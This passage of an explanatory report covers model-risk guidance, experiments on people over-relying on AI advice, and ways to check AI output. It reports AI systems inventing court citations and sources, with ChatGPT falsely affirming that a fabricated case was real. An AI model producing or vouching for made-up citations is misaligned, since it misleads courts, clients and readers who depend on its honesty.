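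The federal agencies also promised a public request for information about model risk and banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) bulletin said in April that the request would come "in the near future", but there was no sign of it by early December. In November, the Federal Reserve's *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026) announced an extension to a separate consultation on how banks manage risks from outside suppliers.

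### A rail franchise and the Aqua Book

The British government's guidance covers models that departments use for their own decisions. In August 2012 the Department for Transport announced it would award the InterCity West Coast rail franchise to FirstGroup. Virgin, which was running the trains, went to court. While preparing their defence, officials found serious errors in how the department had assessed the bids, and the government cancelled the competition on 3 October.

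One error involved the loan that each bidder's owners had to promise in case the franchise ran short of money. A company that offered the government very high payments in later years was more likely to fail, so it needed a larger loan. Officials calculated the amount with a tool that the department had built for another purpose, to estimate how changes in the economy would affect a franchise.

The tool gave its answers in real terms, excluding future inflation, but officials treated them as actual future sums. With inflation of 3% a year, a payment worth £100 million in today's prices would be £156 million in 15 years, so confusing the two makes a distant obligation look much too small. An inquiry led by Sam Laidlaw, then chief executive of the energy company Centrica, found that the mistake had roughly halved the required loans. Officials had also adjusted the amounts at their own discretion,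 and bidders could not check the figures because they were not given the tool. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee put the cost to taxpayers at £50 million or more.

The government then asked Sir Nicholas Macpherson, the top civil servant at the Treasury, to review how departments checked their models. His report in March 2013 identified more than 500 "business critical" models. He recommended that each have a named senior owner responsible for making sure the checks were suitable, and that departments publish lists of these models.

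His review also led to the Aqua Book, a guide to producing and checking analysis that the Treasury published in 2015. It distinguishes verification, which tests whether a model meets its specification, from validation, which checks whether the model is suitable for the question. Verification of the rail tool might have found nothing wrong, since it was designed to work in real terms, but validation should have revealed that officials needed nominal figures.

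The Aqua Book divides responsibility between a commissioner who asks for the work, an analyst who does it, and an assurer who checks it independently. The checking ranges from the analyst's own tests to an external audit, depending on how complex the analysis is and how much harm a mistake could do. Government analysts have since revised the book. The new edition adds an approver, who signs off the work, and advice on AI and other models whose workings are hard to inspect.

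Unlike SR 26-2, the Aqua Book has no exclusion for simple arithmetic. A small spreadsheet may need only a quick check by a colleague, but it needs more if a large contract depends on it. This is sensible, but departments have to recognise for themselves which small spreadsheets matter.

### Does the guidance work?

SR 11-7 was less than ten months old when JPMorgan approved its faulty risk model after an incomplete and hurried review. The guidance did not guarantee good practice, but a large bank might need more than ten months to change how it works. Nobody knows how many bad models reviewers at other banks stopped in that time, because a successful challenge usually leaves no public record.

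No published study seems to measure whether SR 11-7 reduced losses. A researcher could compare banks supervised by the FDIC, which adopted the guidance in 2017, with banks that had been subject to it since 2011. However, most banks supervised by the FDIC are small, and serious losses from models are rare. Suppose 1% of banks suffer such a loss each year and the guidance halves that risk. Over five years, the researcher would expect five losses among 100 banks without the guidance and two or three among 100 banks with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

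There is better evidence on whether banks' own checks are adequate, mostly from Europe. The European Central Bank carried out 200 inspections at 65 large banks for its *Targeted Review of Internal Models*, which it completed in 2021. Supervisors had already approved the models, which the banks used to calculate how much capital they needed. Inspectors still found more than 5,000 shortcomings, and the corrections raised the banks' risk-weighted assets by about €275 billion, or 12%. The banks' validators had therefore missed many problems or failed to get them fixed. The higher figure is not necessarily more accurate, but the review suggests that inspectors who can compel changes find problems that internal reviewers leave unresolved.

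*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022) examines German banks that had begun using their own models to set capital requirements. The models, which supervisors had approved, systematically underestimated how many borrowers would default, and the underestimates were larger at banks that had more to gain from them. The banks also charged these borrowers higher interest rates, which suggests that their lending staff knew about the risk. More expertise would not have solved this problem, because the banks benefited from the errors.

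Both European studies are about binding capital rules, which are stricter than the US guidance and give banks a stronger reason to want low estimates. The studies are therefore only indirect evidence about SR 11-7. Still, banks that fell short under binding rules seem unlikely to do better under guidance they can ignore without criticism, except where a wrong answer would cost them money.

The evidence on the British guidance also covers only whether departments follow it. In *Financial modelling in government* (2022), the National Audit Office found that departments had improved since the Macpherson review, but that their checks varied in quality and they often paid too little attention to uncertainty. Macpherson had recommended nine years earlier that departments publish an up-to-date list of their business-critical models, which is much easier than checking the models, but many had not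 done so.

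## Studies of people relying on AI output

When a bank has a person approve each AI output, it relies on that person to notice the wrong ones. Researchers can test whether people do this by making some of the advice wrong and counting how often people follow it. In most recent experiments, AI advice improved people's average results, but it also led some people to abandon right answers, and many ignored advice that would have helped.

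### False alarms and silent failures

In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had 80 students do a simple flight simulation. All of them had gauges that were always right, and half also had an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to flag a problem, the students who had it missed the problem 41% of the time (an error of omission), while those without an aid missed the same problems 3% of the time. When the aid recommended something that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time (an error of commission).

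*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites a 2010 review in which Parasuraman and Manzey attributed over-reliance in aviation, medicine and the military to how people divide their attention. Someone with several things to watch will look less often at whatever seems safe. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites another review, which found that people made more over-reliance errors with a consistently highly accurate tool than with one whose accuracy varied. This supports the link between e and d in the formula for expected harm, since people seem to check a better tool less.

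Medical researchers mostly measure how often doctors abandon a correct answer after seeing wrong advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies in which this happened in 6% to 11% of cases, and a meta-analysis in which wrong advice made an incorrect decision 26% more likely.

Recent experiments on AI deal almost entirely with errors of commission. But if a chatbot's summary of a patient's file left out a drug allergy, it would cause an error of omission, which a doctor might find harder to catch because nothing on the screen would look wrong.

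### When correcting takes more work

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people in the United States to check figures for greenhouse-gas emissions. Each person saw ten tables from company reports, each with a figure that supposedly came from an AI. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves to control the errors. Half of the participants could reject a figure with a click, while the other half also had to type in the right one.

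The extra work of typing a correction made participants less likely to reject figures, whether the figures were right or wrong. They missed more errors, but their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%. The difference in accuracy disappeared when the researchers accounted for participants' characteristics.

In the experiment, four of the seven scored figures were wrong. In an office where one figure in a hundred is wrong, objecting less often could improve accuracy even more, because most objections would be false alarms. But objecting less often could still increase harm if a missed error does much more damage than a false alarm.

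Neither group did very well, since someone who rejected every figure without looking would have scored 57%. Participants caught 82% of errors in the digits, but just 31% of those they could find only by applying the rules for what counts as a company's emissions. People who inspect spreadsheets likewise find slips more easily than mistakes in reasoning.

Offering a bonus to the most accurate 10% made no difference, though the bonus was only £0.75. People who started with three wrong figures were no better at catching later errors than people who started with three correct ones.

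Participants who were sceptical of AI were more accurate than those who liked it. However, fewer than half of all participants answered the survey about their attitudes, and the researchers could not assign attitudes at random, so something else about the sceptics may explain the difference.

### Experts who give up a right answer

Rosbach and colleagues tested 28 pathology experts, most with more than 15 years' experience. The experts estimated what percentage of the cells in each of 20 tissue images were tumour cells. Two weeks later they repeated the task with estimates from a real AI system that was badly wrong on about half of the images.

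Without a time limit, the AI's estimates reduced the experts' average error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points. But laboratories often need to know only whether a sample is above some threshold, such as the 25% required for one kind of DNA test. In 38 of 560 assessments (7%), an expert who was initially on the right side of 25% followed the AI's estimate to the wrong side. Experts moved from the wrong side to the right one in only 29.

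Both results are possible because the experts gave the AI's estimate almost as much weight as their own. Researchers measure this with the weight of advice:

Weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (AI's estimate − first estimate)

If an expert first says 20%, sees an AI estimate of 40% and settles on 30%, they have moved 10 of the 20 points toward the AI's estimate, giving it a weight of 0.5. Averaging two independent estimates is usually sensible because their errors partly cancel out. But if the true figure is 22%, this expert has gone from nearly right to the wrong side of the threshold.

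Some of the 38 changes may have had nothing to do with the AI, because people often give slightly different estimates two weeks apart, and no group repeated the task without AI. Harmful changes were equally frequent with and without a ten-second limit (19 in 280 assessments each), but the average error in those cases was 28 points with the limit and 19 without.

A randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025 measured the harm from wrong advice more clearly. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that 44 doctors diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). For half of the doctors, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73%, compared with 85% for the others, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. Since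 only half of their recommendations contained errors, the loss in those three cases was probably about twice as large.

All 44 participants had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. The training did not eliminate the problem, and the trial could not show whether it helped because there was no untrained group. About 70% of participants in both groups chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

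In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), Chanda, Wies and colleagues had 46 dermatology doctors answer 16 questions each. After each answer, the doctors saw an AI's answer with links to medical sources and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 71% to 83%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones. In the 48 cases where a doctor was right and the AI was wrong, the doctor gave up the right answer 17 times (35%).

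Harm was much rarer in a trial of AI-assisted lung pathology. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that pathologists adopted a harmful wrong answer from the AI in 12 of 5,264 observations. The AI was wrong in 120 of those observations, so the pathologists adopted about one in ten of its wrong answers.

### Cadets and civilians

Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at the US Army academy at West Point with 702 members of the public from nine countries who were of similar age and had attended university. Participants saw an aircraft for up to ten seconds and decided from its wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. The researchers then gave them advice, which they said came from either an AI or a human analyst, and let them change their answer.

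In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and the public 9.0%. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training may explain the difference. The cadets were also better at the task, scoring 77% in practice rounds to the public's 52%, but the difference in switching remained after the researchers accounted for this. A more serious problem for the training explanation is that the public took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, by which time many more people had experienced AI's mistakes.

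These rates are hard to compare with those from other experiments because some are shares of all cases and others are shares of only the cases where the advice was wrong.

| People | Followed wrong advice, share of all cases | Share of cases with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Lung pathologists | 0.2% | 10% |
| Dermatology doctors | 2% | 35%, if the doctor was right at first |
| West Point cadets | 4% | About 8% |
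| Public | 9% | About 18% |

The second column depends heavily on how often the tool is wrong. Someone estimating expected harm needs the third column, which is closer to (1 − d) × a in the formula. The values in that column still vary widely, partly because the tasks differ. A pathologist can look at the tissue again, but a doctor answering a difficult exam question may have no easy way to check.

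### Ignoring good advice

People also do worse when they trust a tool too little. The doctors in Chanda's study kept a wrong answer in 36% of cases where the AI had given them the right one. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 US doctors written cases and let half of the doctors use GPT-4. Access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve the doctors' diagnostic reasoning, even though GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. The doctors who had access may have rejected good answers or not known how to ask for them.

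Later results are more encouraging. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a second trial by Goh's team, in which doctors using GPT-4 made better decisions about patient care but took longer. It also describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI improved diagnoses, although doctors working with the AI did not clearly do better than AI alone.

Rejecting a computer's correct output can also be deadly. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, a US warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing all 290 people on board. They write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

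Their own evidence on rejecting good advice is weaker. They report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44% of rounds and the public in 45%, and describe these as cases in which the AI contradicted a participant's first answer. But the analysis includes 2,108 rounds, close to the expected total for all the easier rounds with AI advice (938 people × 5 rounds × 4/9, or roughly 2,080). If all of those rounds were included, people who were already right and kept their answer were also counted as rejecting the AI's advice, and the true rate could be much lower.

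People who disagree with an AI are not always wrong. In *Supporting Researcher Control in AI-Assisted Social Media Analysis* (2026), researchers changed about 16% of their labels for social-media posts after seeing an AI's suggestions, and still disagreed with the AI on about 52%. Many of them had noticed that the AI's labels were inconsistent. Labelling a post can be a matter of interpretation, so it is unclear how many of these disagreements were errors by the researchers or the AI.

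### Explanations and citations

Showing users why an AI gave an answer may not help them notice when its reasons are bad. In a randomised study that *AI Consilium* cites, Jabbour and others (2023) gave hospital clinicians deliberately biased AI advice about patients with breathing problems. The advice reduced the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. When it came with images highlighting which parts of an X-ray the AI had used, accuracy fell by 9.1 points, and the difference between the two results could easily be due to chance.

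Citations let a doctor read the source behind an AI's answer. Chanda and colleagues asked doctors whether each source supported the answer. Doctors who had disagreed with the AI adopted its answer more often when at least one source seemed supportive, whether the AI was right or wrong. When the AI was right and a doctor was wrong, the doctor adopted its answer in 77% of cases with such a source and 34% without one. When the AI was wrong and the doctor was right, the doctor resisted its answer in 35% of cases with such a source (8 of 23) and 92% without one (23 of 25).

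The numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign supportive sources at random. Some doctors may have judged a source supportive because the answer had already persuaded them. Still, when citations seemed supportive, 93 answers changed from wrong to right and 15 from right to wrong, a ratio of about six to one. These changes did more good than harm overall, unless losing a right answer does more than six times as much harm as correcting a wrong one does good.

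### Stated confidence

An AI could also show how confident it is in each answer, so that users know which answers to check more carefully. In a 2020 experiment by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, showing the AI's confidence made people's trust follow it more closely, but did not make their final decisions more accurate. One reason was that people and the AI tended to find the same cases difficult, so people had little to add when the AI was unsure.

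Whether this approach helps depends on how well the AI's confidence predicts its errors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 of an AI's 100 answers are wrong, and a reviewer who reads them all equally carefully finds 5 of the errors. The AI then labels 20 answers as low confidence. The reviewer now finds 90% of the errors in those 20 but, reading the rest less carefully, only 10% of the errors there. If 8 of the 10 errors are in the labeled answers, the reviewer finds 7.4 on average. If the labels are no better than chance, only 2 errors are in the labeled answers on average, and the reviewer finds 2.6, compared with 5 without labels.

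Kahn and colleagues tested a related kind of label by describing some advisers as extensively tested and others as still in testing. Cadets changed their answers almost twice as often for advisers labelled extensively tested (8.5% compared with 4.6%), while the public hardly distinguished between the two. The labels had no connection with whether the advice was right in this experiment, though relying on them would be a good habit if they were accurate.

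### Deciding first and giving reasons

Another approach is to have people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. In 2021, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this and two similar methods, making people wait for the advice and making them ask for it. The methods reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, but did not eliminate it. People also gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, which could discourage companies from using them.

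Deciding before seeing the AI's answer does not prevent people from changing their minds for the worse. Doctors in Chanda's study wrote down their own answers first and still gave up some correct ones. Deciding first also takes time, which removes some of the benefit of using a tool. Doctors in the trial by Everett and colleagues did better with the AI than with conventional resources, whether they consulted it before or after forming an opinion, so deciding first was not necessary for the AI to help.

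Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026), in *Think Before You Accept*, found a simpler method, which was to make people give a reason for accepting or rejecting each AI suggestion. Students on a data science course wrote a short research proposal and received eight suggestions from GPT-4.1, four of them deliberately flawed. One, for example, recommended a theory with invented references. About half of the 129 students in the main comparison only had to accept or reject each suggestion, while the others also had to write down their reason.

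Requiring students to give reasons reduced their acceptance of flawed suggestions from 65% to 41%. They accepted 86% of sound suggestions, compared with 81% among students who did not give reasons, so they were not simply rejecting more suggestions of every kind. However, many of the reasons were superficial, and a student who does not know the subject can write a confident reason for accepting an invented theory.

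Extra work helped these students but made Beck's participants less likely to correct errors. This is probably because Tao's students had to give a reason whether they accepted or rejected a suggestion, while Beck's participants had to do extra work only if they rejected a figure. Ordinary software also often makes rejecting output more work than accepting it. Tao and colleagues point out that writing assistants commonly let users accept a long list of changes with one click, but users who want only some of the changes must go through them one by one.

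### Invented citations in court

Lawyers have a strong incentive to check AI output, because opponents and judges can look up what they cite. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York personal injury case, a passenger's lawyers submitted a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When the airline's lawyers could not find the decisions, one of the passenger's lawyers asked ChatGPT whether a cited case was real, and it said yes. In June 2023 the judge imposed a $5,000 fine on the two lawyers and their firm. Asking ChatGPT again was a poor check, because whatever had caused the first error could easily cause another.

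In June 2025, the High Court in London dealt with nonexistent citations in an £89 million claim against a Qatari bank. Of the 45 cases cited, 18 did not exist. The client had done the research with AI and trusted the results, and his solicitor relied on that research without checking it, although any law library could have exposed the problem.

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of court cases involving invented material from AI. By November 2025 it had about 500 entries. This is enough to establish that the 2023 case was not a freak event. But like the spreadsheet failures that Thorne and Collins collected, the entries give no failure rate without the number of uses, which here means filings prepared with AI:

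Rate = filings with invented citations ÷ all filings prepared with AI

Suppose courts find 500 bad filings in one year and 1,000 in the next, while the number of AI-assisted filings rises from one million to four million. The rate has halved, from 0.05% to 0.025%, even though the count has doubled. The count could also fall while the rate rises, if lawyers used AI less but checked it less carefully.

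The count of bad filings is incomplete, and it can rise just because judges have learned to look for them. An AI's wrong summary of a real case is also harder to spot than a case that doesn't exist. Researchers could get a better estimate by choosing filings at random, looking up every citation and asking the lawyers whether they had used AI.

### A consultancy report with invented sources

In July 2025 Australia's employment department published a review of the computer system that penalises jobseekers who do not meet their obligations. The consulting firm Deloitte had written the review for about A$440,000. The Australian Financial Review first reported that Christopher Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, had noticed that it cited academic works that did not exist. The review also contained an invented quotation from the court judgment in Deanna Amato's case, which had helped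 end Robodebt.

Deloitte issued a corrected version, in which it disclosed that it had used GPT-4o for part of the work. The reference list shrank from 141 items to 127. In October the firm agreed to refund the last instalment of its fee. The department said the substance of the review and its recommendations had not changed.

That may be true, because an author can reach a sound conclusion from other evidence and add bad references afterwards. But readers of a report on whether an automated system works lawfully cannot repeat all the analysis, so they depend on the report's sources to judge whether to believe it. An outsider who happened to know the literature found the problem after checking had failed at both Deloitte and the department.

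### Formulas written by AI

There is little direct evidence on how often people accept wrong spreadsheet formulas written by AI. Most tests examine only the tools. In *Large Language Models for Spreadsheets*, Thorne (2025) tested models available in the first half of 2025, giving each one attempt per task. On Panko's wall-building problem, which many students had struggled with, 16 of 20 models calculated the right bid.

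They did much worse at writing one formula to combine two lists of names, remove duplicates, sort them and put surnames first. Only 3 of 17 succeeded. Of the 14 failures, eight produced an error message or a formula that Excel would not accept, so a user would have noticed immediately. The other six mostly returned names in the wrong format or with duplicates, mistakes that are easy to overlook in a long list.

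Another task was to calculate monthly interest by the "bank method", which is based on a 360-day year. Thorne marked only 4 of 18 models correct. But the paper defines the method in two ways, once with 30 days in every month and once with the actual number of days. On a loan of $100,000 at 6%, interest for January would be $500 under the first definition and about $517 under the second. A user who did not know which convention the bank used could receive a working formula and still get the wrong answer.

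Thorne's error rates are now out of date. In July 2025, OpenAI reported that its ChatGPT agent scored 45.5% on SpreadsheetBench, a set of 912 real questions from Excel forums, compared with 20% for Microsoft's Copilot in Excel and about 71% for people. Models have improved greatly since then.

Cheng (2026), in *A Compact Formula-Aware Spreadsheet Abstraction for Large Language Models*, writes that AI tools can still mix up cells and handle formulas less reliably than data. The paper is weak evidence about the best models at the end of 2026, because its example uses GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, and Cheng's company sells software meant to solve this problem.

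People's spreadsheets may not become safer as fast as models improve. Even people who are looking for errors find only about 60% of them, and someone who asks an AI for a formula may be asking because they could not write it themselves. They can still test the formula on a few rows with known answers, which would have exposed the duplicate names but perhaps not the wrong interest convention.

### The strike on a school in Minab

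Over-reliance on AI may have contributed to many deaths in the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reports that Maven, a US military targeting system from the software company Palantir, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

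Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude model at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, The Next Web reported in June.

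The three explanations in the press reports point to different failures, and all could be true at once. If a database still listed the school as a military site, officers could have made the same mistake with paper maps, and a more accurate AI model would not necessarily have helped. If someone raised a warning and others ignored it, the main problem was how the organisation handled objections. Over-reliance on AI would mean that officers accepted the system's output when they had the time and information to recognise that it was wrong.

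Speed could have made any of these failures more likely. Kahn and colleagues report that, before the war, 20 people in an Army corps using Maven matched the performance of a targeting unit that had needed more than 2,000 people during the Iraq war. If 20 people had to review 1,000 targets in one eight-hour shift, with one person checking each target, they would have less than ten minutes per target. Many more people may have reviewed targets in Iran, so this only illustrates how much speed can reduce the time for checking.

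The West Point cadets' low error rate offers little reassurance about such a case, because they had all the information they needed to identify an aircraft and the experiment did not test errors of omission. An officer looking at an outdated target record might have had to notice that something was missing, such as a recent photograph showing a playground. To judge whether over-reliance caused the deaths in Minab, investigators would need to know what the people who approved the strike saw, how old that information was, and whether any warning reached them in time.

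## Ways of checking AI output and their limits

When people have too little time to review every AI output carefully, as may have happened with Maven's targets, they can try to prove an output correct, compare a tool's past outputs with what happened, or have another AI system review the outputs. Each method requires different resources and misses different errors.

| Method | What it can establish | Main cost | What escapes it |
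|---|---|---|---|
| Human review | A person looked and found no error | Skilled time for every output | Errors the reviewer overlooks, and outputs nobody reads |
| Formal proof | A conclusion follows from stated definitions | Writing an exact statement and a complete proof | Wrong facts, and a statement that does not say what people meant |
| Validation by outcomes | How often a tool was right in similar cases | Many cases, and a wait for the results | One-off decisions, rare failures and changed conditions |
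| AI review | Another system looked and found no error | Usually little per output | Mistakes that both systems make |

### Reading all the code

At software companies, human review can fall far behind the volume of code being written. In the third quarter of 2026, engineers at the AI company Anthropic each contributed over 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. By September, its model Claude was writing more than 90% of the company's code contributions. Infobae took both figures from a securities filing and reported them in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (October 2026).

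Suppose an engineer contributed 40 lines of code a day in 2024 (an invented figure). One person could inspect them in 24 minutes at the 100 lines an hour that Panko recommends. Forty-five times as much code is 1,800 lines, which would take one person 18 hours. A team of three, each reading all of it, would spend 54 hours in total, so the company would need nearly seven full-time inspectors for every engineer.

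Lines of code are a crude measure, and some of the extra code is probably routine and needs less attention. AI may also make fewer mistakes per line than people do, but it would have to make 45 times fewer to keep the total number of errors the same, and inspectors would then be looking for those errors in 45 times as much code.

Companies can save some time on inspection by skipping formal meetings, but someone still has to read the code. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) describes how programmers gradually replaced inspection meetings with quicker reviews that each person does alone. It cites a study by Votta in which inspectors found most defects while preparing for the meeting.

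AI-written code may also need more review per change. Kamalı and colleagues cite research in which AI-generated contributions went through more rounds of review than human ones. They propose that reviewers stop inspecting code by hand and supervise AI agents that do it, with people making decisions at key points. They have not tested this proposal, and it would work only if the agents' reviews are good.

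### What 300 clean outputs show

Reviewing a random sample takes much less work than reviewing everything. If a share p of outputs is wrong, the chance that a random sample of n outputs contains no errors is (1 − p)^n. For a sample of 300, this is about 4.9% if p is 1%, and less if p is higher. Someone who finds no errors in 300 outputs can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. When a sample contains no errors, dividing three by the sample size gives the approximate upper limit on the error rate. A single error in the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

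This calculation only works if the reviewer recognises every error in the sample. A reviewer who finds 60% of errors can put the limit no lower than about 1.7%. For a kind of error that the reviewer notices only 10% of the time, the limit is about 10%.

The sample must also resemble the outputs that people will use, so reviewers need a new sample whenever the model or its users change.

Rare, severe errors are a bigger problem because a sample can easily miss them. Suppose a system handles 100,000 payments a year. One payment in 100 has a small error that costs $100, and one in 10,000 has an error that costs $10 million. The small errors cost $100,000 a year and the large ones $100 million. A sample of 300 payments would almost certainly include some of the small errors but have only a 3% chance of including a large one. To show with 95% confidence that large errors affect fewer than one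 payment in 10,000, reviewers would have to check about 30,000 payments and find none. At ten minutes each, that would take 5,000 hours.

Reviewers can check more effectively if they know where a large loss could occur. For example, they might check every payment above $1 million and a random sample of the rest. This approach fails if an ordinary-looking output can do great damage, such as a small change to a formula used for thousands of payments.

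### Proofs that a computer can check

Formal proof can rule out a whole class of errors without anyone reading the argument. On 24 November 2026 OpenAI released an AI-written disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (November 2026), the researcher Sophie Huiberts described the conjecture as one of the two big open problems in optimisation. The proof passed Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs.

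The conjecture was about polyhedra, which are shapes with flat faces, in any number of dimensions. It held that the shortest route along the edges between any two corners never takes more steps than some fixed polynomial in the number of faces and dimensions, such as the square of the number of faces. One family of shapes whose shortest routes grow faster than every polynomial is enough to disprove it.

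To use Lean, a person or an AI writes the definitions, the claim and the proof in a precise language. A small program at Lean's core, the kernel, then checks that each step follows from the definitions, the rules of logic and results that Lean has already checked, and rejects the proof if any step does not. The kernel applies the same check whoever wrote the proof, even an AI model that often makes mistakes. Someone who suspects a bug in the kernel can run the proof through a separately written checker.

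An author's failed attempts do not weaken a proof. In August 2026 OpenAI published Lean files for ten AI-produced results and said that each had cost less than $2,000. Willison (2026) pointed out in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that the company did not say how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. If it had tried 100 problems, the average cost per solution would be up to $20,000, but the ten proofs would be just as sound. Failures do matter when judging a drug, since one that works in only one trial out of ten is probably not a good drug.

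### What Lean leaves to people

A mathematician still has to confirm that a formal statement matches the original problem and judge whether the result matters, as SiliconANGLE (2026) noted about the August proofs. A small difference in wording can make a famous problem trivial.

Lean can accept a correct proof that doesn't answer the question people meant to ask. Suppose someone writing the Hirsch conjecture in Lean mistakenly required every route between two corners to be short, instead of at least one. Lean would then accept a disproof that used ordinary cubes. A 20-dimensional cube, for example, has 40 faces and just over a million corners. Opposite corners are only 20 steps apart, but a route that visits every corner once takes more than a million steps.

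Checking the statement is usually much less work than checking the proof, because the statement and its definitions are far shorter. It is also much less work than code inspection, where a reviewer has to read every line.

Lean also doesn't check whether a result is new, so it would accept a proof that had already been published. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive, Kevin Weil, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a website listing these problems, replied that the model had found existing papers with solutions he had not known about.

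Programmers can also prove that software meets a specification, but they first have to state what the software should do. A careless specification for a program that sorts names might require only that the names come out in alphabetical order. A program that deletes every name would satisfy it, since an empty list is never out of order. The specification also has to require that the output contain the same names as the input.

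Most practical questions are much harder to specify formally than sorting. No formal statement captures whether a loan applicant will repay or whether a patient needs surgery, because the answers depend on facts that do not follow from definitions. Even where a formal proof is possible, it may cover only the easy part, such as the arithmetic in Robodebt.

Narrower automatic checks can work without being told what the spreadsheet is for. Cheng describes a method that works out what type of value each cell could contain, such as text, a date or a number, and flags formulas that combine types in an invalid way. It would flag a formula that added the text "abc" to a number, whether a person or an AI had written it. It would not flag the wrong formula in JPMorgan's risk model, because the sum of two rates and their average are both numbers.

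### Counting cancers in Sweden

When nobody can prove that an answer is right, it may still be possible to check it by waiting to see what happens. A Swedish trial of AI in breast cancer screening took this approach with about 106,000 women. Gommers and colleagues published the full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026 as *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

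The researchers randomly assigned each woman to one of two groups. In one group, two radiologists read every mammogram, which is the usual practice in Sweden. In the other, AI software scored each mammogram for the risk of cancer and marked suspicious areas. Two radiologists read the mammograms with the highest scores, and one radiologist read the rest. The trial therefore tested radiologists working with AI, not AI on its own.

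Some cancers were too small or faint for anyone to see at screening. The researchers followed the women for two years and counted interval cancers, which are those that doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one. They could then estimate sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening finds:

Sensitivity = cancers found at screening ÷ (cancers found at screening + interval cancers)

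Screening with AI detected 338 of 420 cancers (80.5%), compared with 262 of 355 (73.8%) without AI. In January 2026, ecancer reported that the AI group had no more false alarms and that interim results had shown radiologists had 44% less reading to do.

This is strong evidence that the software did not make screening worse, and the researchers could get it without understanding how the software worked. Random assignment made the groups similar, and following women with clear results gave the researchers a chance to find what the radiologists had missed.

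How much the women benefited is less certain. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers, a 12% reduction that could easily be due to chance. Radiologists would have found some of the other extra cancers at the next screening, and a few might never have caused harm. Most of the improvement in sensitivity came from finding more cancers at screening. If the AI group had had 93 interval cancers, the same as the other group, its sensitivity would still have been 78%.

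### Decisions with too few outcomes

The mammography trial worked because screening produces thousands of similar decisions, and doctors can usually recognise the outcome of each one within two years. Even so, the first women joined in 2021 and the full results did not appear until 2026. A company that updates its AI model every few months would have replaced it many times before such a trial ended. Researchers would need even longer to find out whether AI-supported screening saves lives.

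Some decisions take decades to evaluate, so checking an AI's advice against the outcome can reveal a mistake too late to prevent the loss. If an AI helps to design a hospital's ventilation or a pension fund's investment plan, people may not discover a mistake until they have built the hospital or retired.

AI advice on one-off decisions is hard to check even when the result comes quickly. Suppose a company considering a merger thinks its AI adviser is equally likely to be the kind that is right 90% of the time or the kind that is right only 60% of the time. If the adviser is right about the merger, the odds that it is the 90% kind rise from even to just 3 to 2, because a 60% adviser would often have been right too. Few companies merge often enough to see the eight correct answers in a row that would raise the odds to about 26 to 1.

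The company could test the adviser on past mergers instead. But the AI may have read about those mergers during training, so it could remember the results without being able to predict new ones. Past mergers may also differ from the present one in ways that matter. Testing on them is still better than not testing, especially if they are recent or obscure.

### AI reviewers

AI systems can review far more output than people can, and they sometimes find errors that people have missed. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic used its Claude Mythos Preview model to find weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secure. Cryptographers usually invite other experts to attack their methods, so people had probably looked for these weaknesses without finding them. Willison reports that Anthropic spent $100,000 running the model and told it that it was "not looking for low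 hanging fruit".

Kamalı and colleagues cite a finding that programmers reviewing code with help from AI noticed more minor problems, but no more severe ones. They suggest that AI may draw reviewers' attention to the easier problems. A long list of small corrections can also make a review look more thorough than it was.

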